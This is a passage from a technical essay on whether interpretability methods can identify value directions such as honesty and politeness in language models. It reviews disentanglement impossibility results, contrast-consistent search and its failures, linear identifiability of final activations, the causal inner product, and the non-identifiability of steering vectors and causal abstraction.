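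As an example, we can take honesty and politeness scores that are independent and each evenly spread between 0 and 10, and compare two texts that differ only in honesty.

| Step | Honest text | Less honest text |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and politeness | (9, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Percentiles | (0.90, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Gaussian values | (1.28, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After the 45-degree turn | (0.91, −0.91) | (0, 0) |
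| Back to percentiles | (0.82, 0.18) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Back to the scale of 0 to 10 | (8.2, 1.8) | (5, 5) |

The new coordinates are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 10. Lowering honesty by 4 points changes both of them, by 3.2 points in opposite directions.

Suppose that a network computes its activations from the factors by some function m, so that h = m(c). Let c′ = f(c). Then h = m(f⁻¹(c′)), and premise 3 allows that function too. Both accounts predict the same distribution of activations. But a representation in which each coordinate follows one entry of c is completely entangled with respect to c′, and vice versa. A method that uses only activations returns the same answer whichever account is correct, so it must be wrong in at least one case. More data cannot help, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of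 Disentangled Representations*, because the two accounts agree on the whole distribution, not just on a sample from it.

The theorem covers only independent factors, though its authors expect a similar result for dependent ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's percentile construction suggests how to extend the theorem to them. It uses conditional percentiles to turn dependent factors into independent ones, which can then be rotated as before.

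### What happened in 12,000 attempts

Methods may still work in practice despite the impossibility theorem, because the data people care about may be easier than the worst case. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six leading methods on seven sets of images with known factors. Each method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuilds the image from them. Each adds its own penalty to encourage separate coordinates. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, which set such things as the network's starting weights.

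The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in how disentangled the models were. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. In many cases, the seed made enough difference for a run with a poor setting to beat a run with a good one.

The study found no reliable way to recognise, without labels, the runs that happened to separate the factors. Measures that need no labels, such as how accurately a model rebuilds its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Finding the best setting on one labelled data set and using it on another helped only a little. When the researchers kept the same measure of disentanglement, the transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 59.3% of trials. When they changed the measure too, the figure fell to 54.9%, close to chance.

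Locatello and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an extended version of the study, for which they trained over 14,000 models on eight data sets. The networks were small and the images simple, so we can infer little about language models from the percentages. But the problem of selecting a model still applies to them. Some of the 12,000 models had separated the factors well, but nobody could tell which without labels. Locatello (2021) found in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to tell.

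### Linear mixing of independent factors

The linear representation hypothesis contradicts the third premise. If h = Ac, the mixing function is linear rather than arbitrary, and independence becomes much more useful for identifying the separate factors.

Suppose c₁ and c₂ are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, so that the points fill a square. The 45-degree rotation is now detectable because it stands the square on one corner. When d₁ is at its maximum of 1.41, d₂ has to be 0, but when d₁ is 0, d₂ can lie anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41. d₁ and d₂ are therefore not independent, even though they are uncorrelated, so the analyst can rule this rotation out.

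Adding independent variables makes the result more Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape that is 0 for a Gaussian, is −1.2 for each original factor and −0.6 for each rotated coordinate. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) therefore finds the original axes by looking for the least Gaussian directions. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that this kind of analysis can identify the factors, except for their order and scaling, if they are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian.

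Values are not independent of each other. Schwartz's circle is a theory of which values go together, and texts that praise tradition will often praise conformity as well. If values were independent, unlabelled data could single them out under the linear representation hypothesis.

Linear ICA goes wrong in an instructive way when factors are related. Suppose that honest texts tend to be polite, with c₂ = 0.6c₁ + 0.8s, where s is the part of politeness that has nothing to do with honesty. Let c₁ and s be independent and non-Gaussian, each with variance 1. Substituting into the formula for the activation gives

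h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ = c₁(a₁ + 0.6a₂) + s(0.8a₂).

The independent factors in these data are c₁ and s, so ICA returns those. Its first coordinate measures honesty correctly, but the corresponding direction is a₁ + 0.6a₂, so steering along it adds 0.6 units of politeness for every unit of honesty. Its second coordinate measures how much politer a text is than expected from its honesty, rather than politeness itself. If honesty instead equalled 0.6 times politeness plus an independent remainder, ICA would recover politeness but not honesty.

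The result is statistically identifiable, since with enough data every run finds the same two factors, but those factors are not the two values.

### Biases that happen to fit

Defenders of unsupervised methods can instead dispute the fourth premise, because no real method is neutral between all the descriptions that fit the data. Architectures, penalties and training procedures all favour some solutions, and a network that represents honesty is unlikely to do so through percentiles, a rotation and percentiles again. A preference for simple descriptions would rule out most of the theorem's infinite family. Locatello and colleagues accept this, writing that the data may have structure that a method with a suitable bias could exploit, and that their theorem does not make disentanglement hopeless in practice.

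I would be a mistake to dismiss this.

The preference for simplicity gives good reason to reject the stranger constructions, but not the Gaussian rotation, because both descriptions there are linear and each needs a matrix of four numbers.

In other cases a bias helps only if it matches the process that generated the data. Imagine two networks that produce the same activations with the same frequencies, one built on the factors c and the other on f(c). A method biased towards c gives the same output for both, which is right for the first network and wrong for the second. A researcher can find out which solutions the method prefers by studying it. But whether that preference suits a particular network depends on how the network's factors relate to its activations, and unlabelled activations cannot reveal this. Locatello and colleagues therefore require a bias in both the method and the data.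 The method must favour a specific set of solutions, and those solutions must be the true ones for the data. Checking the match takes outside evidence, such as labels or interventions.

### The search for what a model knows

Interpretability researchers had the same difficulty when they looked for a direction in language models that represents truth. This search matters for honesty because dishonesty is commonly defined as output that contradicts what the model represents as true.

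Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It starts from pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After subtracting the average activation of each group, which removes most of the difference between the words "yes" and "no", it trains a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. The training uses no labels and minimises the average of

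[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second discourages the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the criterion does not favour truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it is absent. The probabilities then always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible value.

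A second theorem applies to any probe and any target classification, using a corrected version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Replacing both probabilities with 1 minus themselves wherever the probe disagrees with the target gives a new probe that matches the target on every question and has the same loss. For example, a pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the impossibility of unsupervised disentanglement.

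These proofs show that rival probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them, so the paper also reports experiments. In one, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla-70B, a language model from DeepMind. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance (50%). Two simpler unsupervised methods had learned to tell the two words apart, as had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

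Opinions are a more realistic test than the word "Banana" at the end of a review, because they are common in real text. When the prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the film, the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt didn't give her opinion on the case at hand and only showed that she always answers wrongly about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, and the others gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

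The label "Alice's opinion" is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the explicit version might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one Alice used. Both interpretations fit the results equally well.

They also doubted that more consistency conditions would solve the problem. A good language model has to predict what people with different beliefs will write, so it probably represents many sets of beliefs, each of which can be as consistent as the model's own. A search for the model's honesty or fairness faces the same obstacle, since a model can also represent the values of every character it writes.

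### After 2023

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues later tried to repair CCS in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They sorted the contrast pairs into clusters and normalised each cluster separately, so that a distracting feature such as Alice's opinion would be removed before the search began.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS picks the directions it does. The second term of the loss favours directions along which the activations vary most. This often helps, because researchers write contrast pairs so that the intended feature varies a lot, but the term equally favours any other feature that varies more. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy over 30 seeds was a steady 100% on a set of simple comparisons, but averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points on SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from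 another.

Schouten and Bloem replaced the training in CCS with an equation that has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the random seed. The solution also gives eigenvalues, numbers that indicate how many contrasting features a data set contains. The data sets on which CCS was unreliable did not isolate a single feature. The eigenvalues are therefore useful for detecting that there are several candidates, but they don't show which one is truth.

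The best evidence for the optimists comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). Its method searches for a set of true-or-false labels rather than a direction. The model must be able to predict the labels from one another, and they must obey simple logical rules, such as that two different answers cannot both be true. The method then fine-tunes the model on those labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the correct labels.

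In the same paper, the researchers set a deliberately impossible task. They asked which of two poems was better and counted whichever one mentioned the sun as correct. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model connects good poetry with the sun. Together, the results fit the theory well. A pretrained model's existing concepts are a strong inductive bias, which succeeds when the concept people want is already prominent in the model.

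Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature stands out more than the one being sought. They used Llama 3.1 8B and several methods, including CCS and a method related to Wen and colleagues' that uses less compute. In one test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2.

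Other tests involved features closer to values. One set of political statements had labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which were unrelated to each other. With a prompt about which statements were correct, almost every method sorted them by political leaning instead. On comments from news sites, nearly all methods followed toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even with a prompt about explicitness. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels for a test set. Someone who used the same methods on a question without known answers would get a classifier for political leaning and couldn't tell from its output.

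## Which facts about value directions survive a change of coordinates

A language model provides more evidence than unlabelled activations alone, because it also predicts words. Training adjusts the weights to improve those predictions and constrains the activations only indirectly. The predictions determine much about the activations, but not the angle between the model's honesty and politeness directions.

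### What next-word prediction fixes

At its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation h by an output matrix U. Each token y has its own row u(y) in this matrix, and the token's score is the dot product u(y)·h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, with p(y) proportional to exp(u(y)·h).

Suppose that two separately trained models give every token the same probability after every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a single invertible matrix then relates their final activations. The proof is short. For any two tokens y and z, dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

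log(p(y)/p(z)) = (u(y) − u(z))·h.

If the second model has activation h′ and output vectors u′, equal probabilities imply

(u(y) − u(z))·h = (u′(y) − u′(z))·h′.

If h contains n numbers, we can collect n such pairs of tokens and write the differences as the rows of two matrices, L and L′. The equations then become Lh = L′h′, so h′ = L′⁻¹Lh. The matrix L′⁻¹L is the same for every text.

The last step requires L and L′ to be invertible. This is the paper's diversity condition, which holds when the differences between output vectors include n that are linearly independent. This takes at least n + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, far more than its activations have dimensions, so the condition is easy to meet.

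The final activation is therefore linearly identifiable, but the concepts in it are not. As in the toy network, "pleasant to deal with" and "bluntness" fit as well as honesty and politeness do. If h = Ac, then Mh = (MA)c, so a change of coordinates M changes the directions but not the concept strengths c.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have activations of different lengths. The linear relation then holds only between the parts of the activations that contribute to the scores. In the simplest case, this part is the overlap between the space that the activations span and the space that the differences between output vectors span. Its dimension is the same in every model with the same outputs, but anything outside it can differ arbitrarily between these models. One model might store the square of politeness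 in a number that has no effect on the scores, while another stores zero there. A linear probe would find the square in the first model but not in the second, although the two write identical text.

The paper's title refers to properties shared by either all models with the same outputs or none of them. For example, a model can be given a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose a linear probe can predict the model's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" from its activation for the text alone, using only the part of that activation that affects the outputs. Then every other model with the same outputs has such a probe too. The same would hold for "Is the speaker honest?", but the probe would predict the model's answer, which may be wrong.

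### The 60-degree pair in new coordinates

For the earlier pair of directions, honesty at v₁ = (1, 0) and politeness at v₂ = (0.5, 0.87), let M have the rows (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15). These rows are the dual readouts w₁ and w₂, so Mh is simply (c₁, c₂). Honesty now has the direction (1, 0) and politeness (0, 1). Replace h by Mh and U by UM⁻¹, and every score stays the same, because

(UM⁻¹)(Mh) = Uh.

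A text with one unit of each value has the activation h = (1.5, 0.87), and a token with the output vector (2, 0) gets a score of 3. In the new coordinates the activation is (1, 1) and the output vector is (2, 1), so the score is still 3. The two versions give the same output for every prompt, but the angle between the value directions is 60 degrees in the first and 90 degrees in the second. Other choices of M can give any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. The function from text to probabilities therefore does not determine the cosine between two value directions.

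| Fact about the pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A linear readout recovers each value exactly | yes | yes |
| The directions are linearly independent | yes | yes |
| Dimension of the space they span | 2 | 2 |
| Change in the dual readout of politeness when honesty rises by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between the directions | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the naive readout of politeness when honesty rises by 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
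| Honesty left after ablating its direction, for c = (1, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |

The first four facts hold in any coordinates, and the last three depend on which coordinates are chosen. The ablation in the last row matters most in practice. The ablation code takes a dot product between the activation and the direction, so its result depends on the angle. Running the same code on both versions therefore overshoots in one and removes honesty exactly in the other.

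*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* sorts common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Every invertible linear map preserves exact rank, linear spans and the dimension of the intersection of two subspaces. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve cosines, nearest neighbours and the leading principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). Rotations also preserve distances and the size of an intervention, but rescaling does not. If a difference in means is v in the old coordinates, the same texts give Mv after an invertible linear map M, and adding it has the same effect on the output. The direction of greatest variance can change completely, since M can stretch any axis.

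When a change of coordinates turns a direction v into Mv, a probe's readout w has to become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same values. The product w·v, which measures how much steering along v changes the reading, then stays fixed, but the cosine between w and v can change. For the honesty direction and its dual readout, the cosine is 0.87 before the change and 1 after it. Software stores both directions and readouts as lists of n numbers, and researchers often compare them by cosine as if they were the same kind of object.

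A linear change of coordinates turns Schwartz's circle of 20 value directions into an ellipse and makes the intervals between them uneven. But the directions still span two dimensions, opposing values still point in exactly opposite directions, and the order around the circle stays the same or reverses as a whole. Adding the directions of a value's two neighbours still gives 1.9 times that value's direction. A test of rank, order and opposition would therefore give the same result in any coordinates, whereas a comparison with the ideal cosines would depend partly on the coordinates chosen.

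### A particular network has particular weights

One can object that researchers study a single trained network rather than a whole class of equivalent models, and that the angles between directions in that network are facts about it. The network's architecture also restricts which changes of coordinates are possible. Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each layer, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the activation h by the root mean square of its entries. This equals the length of h up to a constant factor.

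A rotation does not change lengths, so normalising and rotating can happen in either order. *QuaRot* (2024) uses a theorem by Ashkboos and colleagues to rotate the activations between a transformer's blocks without changing its output. It multiplies the rotation into each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the reverse rotation into each matrix that reads from it. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which treats one direction differently from the others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that moving this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices makes rotations work there too.

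Other linear maps change the network's computation. Normalising Mh and then undoing M gives h divided by the length of Mh, but the next layer should receive h divided by the length of h. The error is a factor that varies from text to text, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it. Rotations preserve angles, so rotating a network's residual stream does not change the cosine between the honesty and politeness directions.

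The objection holds for the residual stream, but not everywhere in the network. RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale after dividing, and an engineer can move these scales into the next matrix, as *QuaRot* does. If the second coordinate has a scale of 2, the 60-degree pair is 60 degrees apart before the scaling and 74 degrees apart after it. Coordinates can be changed more freely inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. In the standard design, the head compares two vectors, a query and a key, only through their dot product. A matrix applied to the keys can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the queries, so angles among queries alone are arbitrary even for someone who has the weights. Rotary position encoding, a common way of representing word order, reduces this freedom without removing it.

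Even in the residual stream, the angle has only a narrow role in the computation. Each later layer reads h through its own weights, which can be dual readouts, and the overlap doesn't affect those. The angle does affect normalisation, because it changes the length of a sum. If a text has three units of politeness and no honesty, adding one unit of honesty increases the length from 3 to 3.61 at 60 degrees and to 3.16 at 90 degrees. After division by the length, the dual readout of politeness falls from 1 to 0.83 at 60 degrees and to 0.95 at 90 degrees. In a real model, the difference would be tiny, because the rest of the text's content makes up nearly all of the length.

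*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts that an angle can be a fact about one trained network, but says that any broader claim requires showing that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs. The narrower fact concerns one set of weights at a specified place in the network, with the angle measured by the ordinary dot product. An angle that recurs over many runs is also a fact about what the architecture, data and training procedure tend to produce. It cannot be a fact about the model's input-output behaviour alone, because another network could behave identically with a different angle.

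Jiang and colleagues found that the training objective does not determine the ordinary dot product, but that gradient descent can still favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, compared the directions of 27 simple concepts, such as male versus female and English versus French, in the output matrices of two models. In LLaMA-2, most pairs of concepts that can vary freely were close to orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, but in Gemma-2B the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning. A cosine of 0.3 between two value directions could therefore indicate how the values are related in LLaMA-2 but indicate little in Gemma-2B.

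### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues wanted a better way to measure angles. They define a causal inner product as any inner product (a generalised dot product) that gives zero for every pair of causally separable concepts, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to.

To compute one, they treat the rows of the output matrix as a cloud of points, one for each token in the vocabulary, and take its covariance matrix, Cov(u). For two concept directions a and b among the output vectors, such as the average of u("queen") − u("king") and similar differences, the causal inner product is

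⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀCov(u)⁻¹b.

The formula rests on the assumption that, for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the reading on one concept is uncorrelated with the reading on any concept separable from it. Even with this assumption, n numbers remain free, and the researchers set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing among the alternatives.

This measure has an advantage over the cosine because it does not depend on the coordinates. When M changes the output vectors, it also changes their covariance, and the two effects cancel exactly. The measure also has a meaning in terms of outputs. Each concept direction a among the output vectors has a matching steering direction, Cov(u)⁻¹a, which changes the score of every token by some amount. The inner product of two concepts is the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the score changes that their steering directions cause.

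The steering directions worked in the experiments. LLaMA-2's most likely next word after "Long live the" was originally "king". Adding the male-to-female direction at moderate strength changed it to "queen". In a wider test, the same direction raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of the capitalised "King" against "king".

The causal inner product, though, is a circular test of whether values are separate, because it is defined to make separable concepts orthogonal. Finding them orthogonal therefore cannot show that the model represents them separately. For any linearly independent set of directions, some inner product makes them orthogonal. Taking the ordinary dot product after applying M does this for the 60-degree pair. So if researchers can choose the inner product, orthogonality shows only that the directions are linearly independent. *Towards Atoms of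 Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines an "atomic inner product" on hidden activations to be zero between any two of its proposed basic units.

Park and colleagues did not fit the covariance formula to their 27 concepts, so the results were not entirely determined in advance. Related concepts, such as the verb forms and the language pairs, had clearly non-zero products. So did capitalisation and most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. A large product is therefore informative, but one near zero means very little. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) applied the same covariance adjustment to other material and found that joy and sadness were almost orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random, unrelated objects were also almost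 orthogonal, as were concepts in an output matrix that had never been trained.

The adjustment explains much of this. It rescales the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, which pushes the tokens' vectors apart. If there were as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all the vectors orthogonal, and any invented classification of the tokens would then look perfectly organised. Gemma-2B has many more tokens than dimensions, but even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space of 2,048 dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* treats near-zero causal inner products as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, but the results for joy, sadness and nonsense make that a weak inference.

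The method is also poorly suited to values because it needs pairs of single tokens that differ in one concept. Golechha and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to define truthfulness or sycophancy with such pairs. Even the pair "king" and "queen" is ambiguous, because the two differ in sex, first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

### Models that almost agree

The theorems assume that two models have exactly the same outputs, which no two training runs achieve. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee a nearly linear relation between the models' activations. They measured the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are equal.

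Their construction starts with a model whose output vectors all have the same length. In a second model, the positions of these vectors are shuffled, and each input's activation moves with the vector for its most probable label. The most probable label for every input is the same in both models, but no linear map relates their activations. Lengthening the output vectors raises the probability of that label in both models, so their outputs converge. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the activations, stayed at or below 0.001.

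A value that is linearly readable in one model could fail to be so in another whose predictions are almost the same, because the two may disagree about very improbable tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence between them. But the proof by Roeder and colleagues uses logarithms of probability ratios, and there the difference is 6.9. Only a few next tokens are plausible after most texts, so language models can disagree in this way about many tokens.

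Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers after ordinary training. Two networks with two-dimensional activations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their canonical correlation was 0.55. The networks performed about equally well, but their predictions were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment does not show how often the theorem's extreme case occurs.

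The paper also gives a stricter measure of distance, based on log-probabilities, that does limit how different the activations can be. If the distance is ε and each activation has n numbers, the dissimilarity is at most 2nε, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its activation, ε would have to be below about 0.00012 for this limit to be less than 1. Even the small image classifiers were too far apart for the limit to be useful.

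Scale may make networks' representations more similar even where the guarantee does not. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units on an artificial classification task and found that the wider ones had more similar activations. Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of separately trained models came closer to being linearly related as data and network size grew. Large language models may therefore differ from one another much less than the worst case allows, though the networks in the width experiment were far smaller.

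All these theorems concern the final activation, while most interpretability research, including much of the search for values, studies earlier layers. Equal outputs guarantee less about those layers. One network could store honesty linearly at its tenth layer, while another could store it in a curved form that its eleventh layer makes linear, and both would produce the same text. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of these intermediate activations as an open problem.

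## What steering and causal tests leave undetermined

If adding a vector v to a model's activations makes the model more honest, it doesn't follow that v is the model's representation of honesty, because many different vectors can have the same effect. People often make this inference when steering succeeds.

Suppose a researcher scores a model's answers for honesty. Adding a small multiple α of a vector v to the activation changes the score by about α(g·v), where g is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. Two vectors with the same dot product with g therefore have about the same effect on the score. For the earlier pair of directions at 60 degrees, let g be the dual readout of honesty, (1, −0.58). The honesty direction v₁ = (1, 0) and the sum v₁ + v₂ = (1.5, 0.87) both have a dot product of about 1 with g. The sum also adds a unit of politeness,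 but a researcher who scores only honesty cannot detect that difference.

Under the linear approximation, each prompt adds at most one equation about v, even if the gradient differs between prompts. With 100 prompts and an activation of 4,096 numbers, at least 3,996 dimensions of v remain undetermined. Scoring politeness as well would distinguish v₁ from v₁ + v₂, but researchers can only test for side effects they have thought of.

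### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even the model's complete output does not determine v. Let o be the list of scores for every possible next token. To first order, steering gives

o ≈ o₀ + αJv,

where o₀ is the output without steering and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each token's score responds to each number in h. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. For any such vector,

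J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the output. If the output responds only to the first two of three numbers, for example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) steer the model identically. Every multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a null space. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in h, so it has many more rows than columns, and its shape does not guarantee a null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on earlier evidence that the effective rank of J is low, which means that the output responds only weakly to most directions. Vectors that differ in those directions therefore have similar effects but are not equivalent.

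The null space would also have to be the same for all inputs, because J changes with the text. Suppose h has two numbers, and the output responds only to the first for one text and only to the second for another. Each text then has a nonzero null space, but the two share only the zero vector. The paper's definition of equivalence requires equal outputs for every prompt. The paper argues that more prompts would not help, but this assumes a shared null space, which the paper does not measure.

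Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space indirectly. They collected activations on 200 prompts, counted the directions along which these varied appreciably (about 60 in one model and 116 to 139 in the other) and treated the remaining dimensions as the null space. But with one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so this method would find a large null space in any network with thousands of dimensions. Steering along a direction can also have a strong effect even if activations rarely vary along it. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the dimensions they treated as the null space are the ones along which steering has no effect.

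Even a null space shared by all inputs would barely weaken the claim that v represents honesty, because v + v₀ would be the honesty vector plus a component that has no effect on the network. The politeness in v₁ + v₂ is a more serious problem because it does affect the network.

### Random directions in a large space

The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, the researchers computed a steering vector v as the difference in means over 50 contrast pairs, then made a second vector by adding a random unit vector at right angles to v. They steered with each vector on 100 held-out prompts and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait.

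The researchers compared the scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible. The average d over ten random vectors per trait was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the effect sizes were all below 0.27.

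Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that many different vectors steer a model equally well. Their results could also mean that none of the vectors steered it much. The paper plots trait scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3 but gives no effect size for the steering vector v compared with no steering. If v barely changes the score, almost any vector will match it.

The comparison with the principal component makes this explanation more likely. A principal component has no natural sign, so p and −p describe the variation equally well. If p made the outputs as positive in sentiment as v did, −p should make them about as negative, and the comparison would depend on which sign the software returned. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so the researchers apparently did not choose the signs to match v. With strong steering, some of the ten comparisons should therefore have shown a large difference,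 but none did.

A random perturbation would make little difference even if honesty had exactly one direction. A random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so adding it would barely change the honesty reading. The perturbation may also have been small compared with the honesty vector v, since the paper's formula does not scale v to length 1. If v had length 10, adding a unit vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees. The paper also tested 50 random directions for each trait, but these have the same weakness. Adding a politeness vector to the honesty vector would be a better test.

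The paper's comparison of raw token scores is evidence against the null-space explanation. The perturbations were as long as v and would have left the scores unchanged if they had been in the null space, but they moved the scores by 54% to 105% as much as v did. The paper emphasises that adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. This is expected from geometry alone, because replacing v with a perpendicular vector of equal length is a move √2 times as long as adding one. In a network equally sensitive to all directions, adding the vector would therefore change the scores 0.71 times as much as replacing v. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73.

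The paper's explanation for the unchanged trait scores is that random changes to the output are incoherent and do not push any trait consistently one way. This is plausible, but it would also be true of a model with a single direction for each trait.

A small effect size does not establish equivalence. In one comparison of two independent sets of 100 outputs, Cohen's d has a standard error of about 0.14, so an estimate of 0.12 is compatible with both no difference and a true difference of 0.3. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval has to lie within limits chosen beforehand. In a further test on several kinds of prompt, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The authors attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits, but higher variance also increases the standard deviation in the denominator of Cohen's d.

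Wollschläger and colleagues' cones of refusal directions are better evidence that a behaviour can have several steering vectors, because those directions have been shown to control refusal. Failed steering is also hard to interpret. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that different steering methods work on different behaviours, and that a method may fail because its form does not match the model's representation.

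### Swapping activations to test an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the network might implement and checks whether the network's internal variables respond to changes as the algorithm's do. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses two-digit addition as an example. The algorithm might have a variable for carrying the one, which is on for 27 + 64 = 91 and off for 18 + 11 = 29. If the algorithm adds 27 and 64 but takes the carry variable from the second sum, it gets 81.

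To test the network, the researcher runs it on both sums, takes the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry in the second run, and copies it into the first. The network should then output 81 as well. The proportion of swaps that give the algorithm's answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This test requires a specific answer for each pair of inputs, whereas a steering test only requires the output to move in the right direction.

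The carry may not have its own neurons, so the researcher also needs an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates and then applies the inverse of φ. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, learns φ by gradient descent. It normally restricts φ to rotations, so each swap replaces the part of an activation that lies along a direction or in a subspace.

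### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty, since any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
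2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from some activation at each layer.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, and a sufficiently complicated φ can compute the algorithm's variable from that input. After a swap, the inverse of φ can produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer. The map can therefore contain the algorithm even if the network does not use it.

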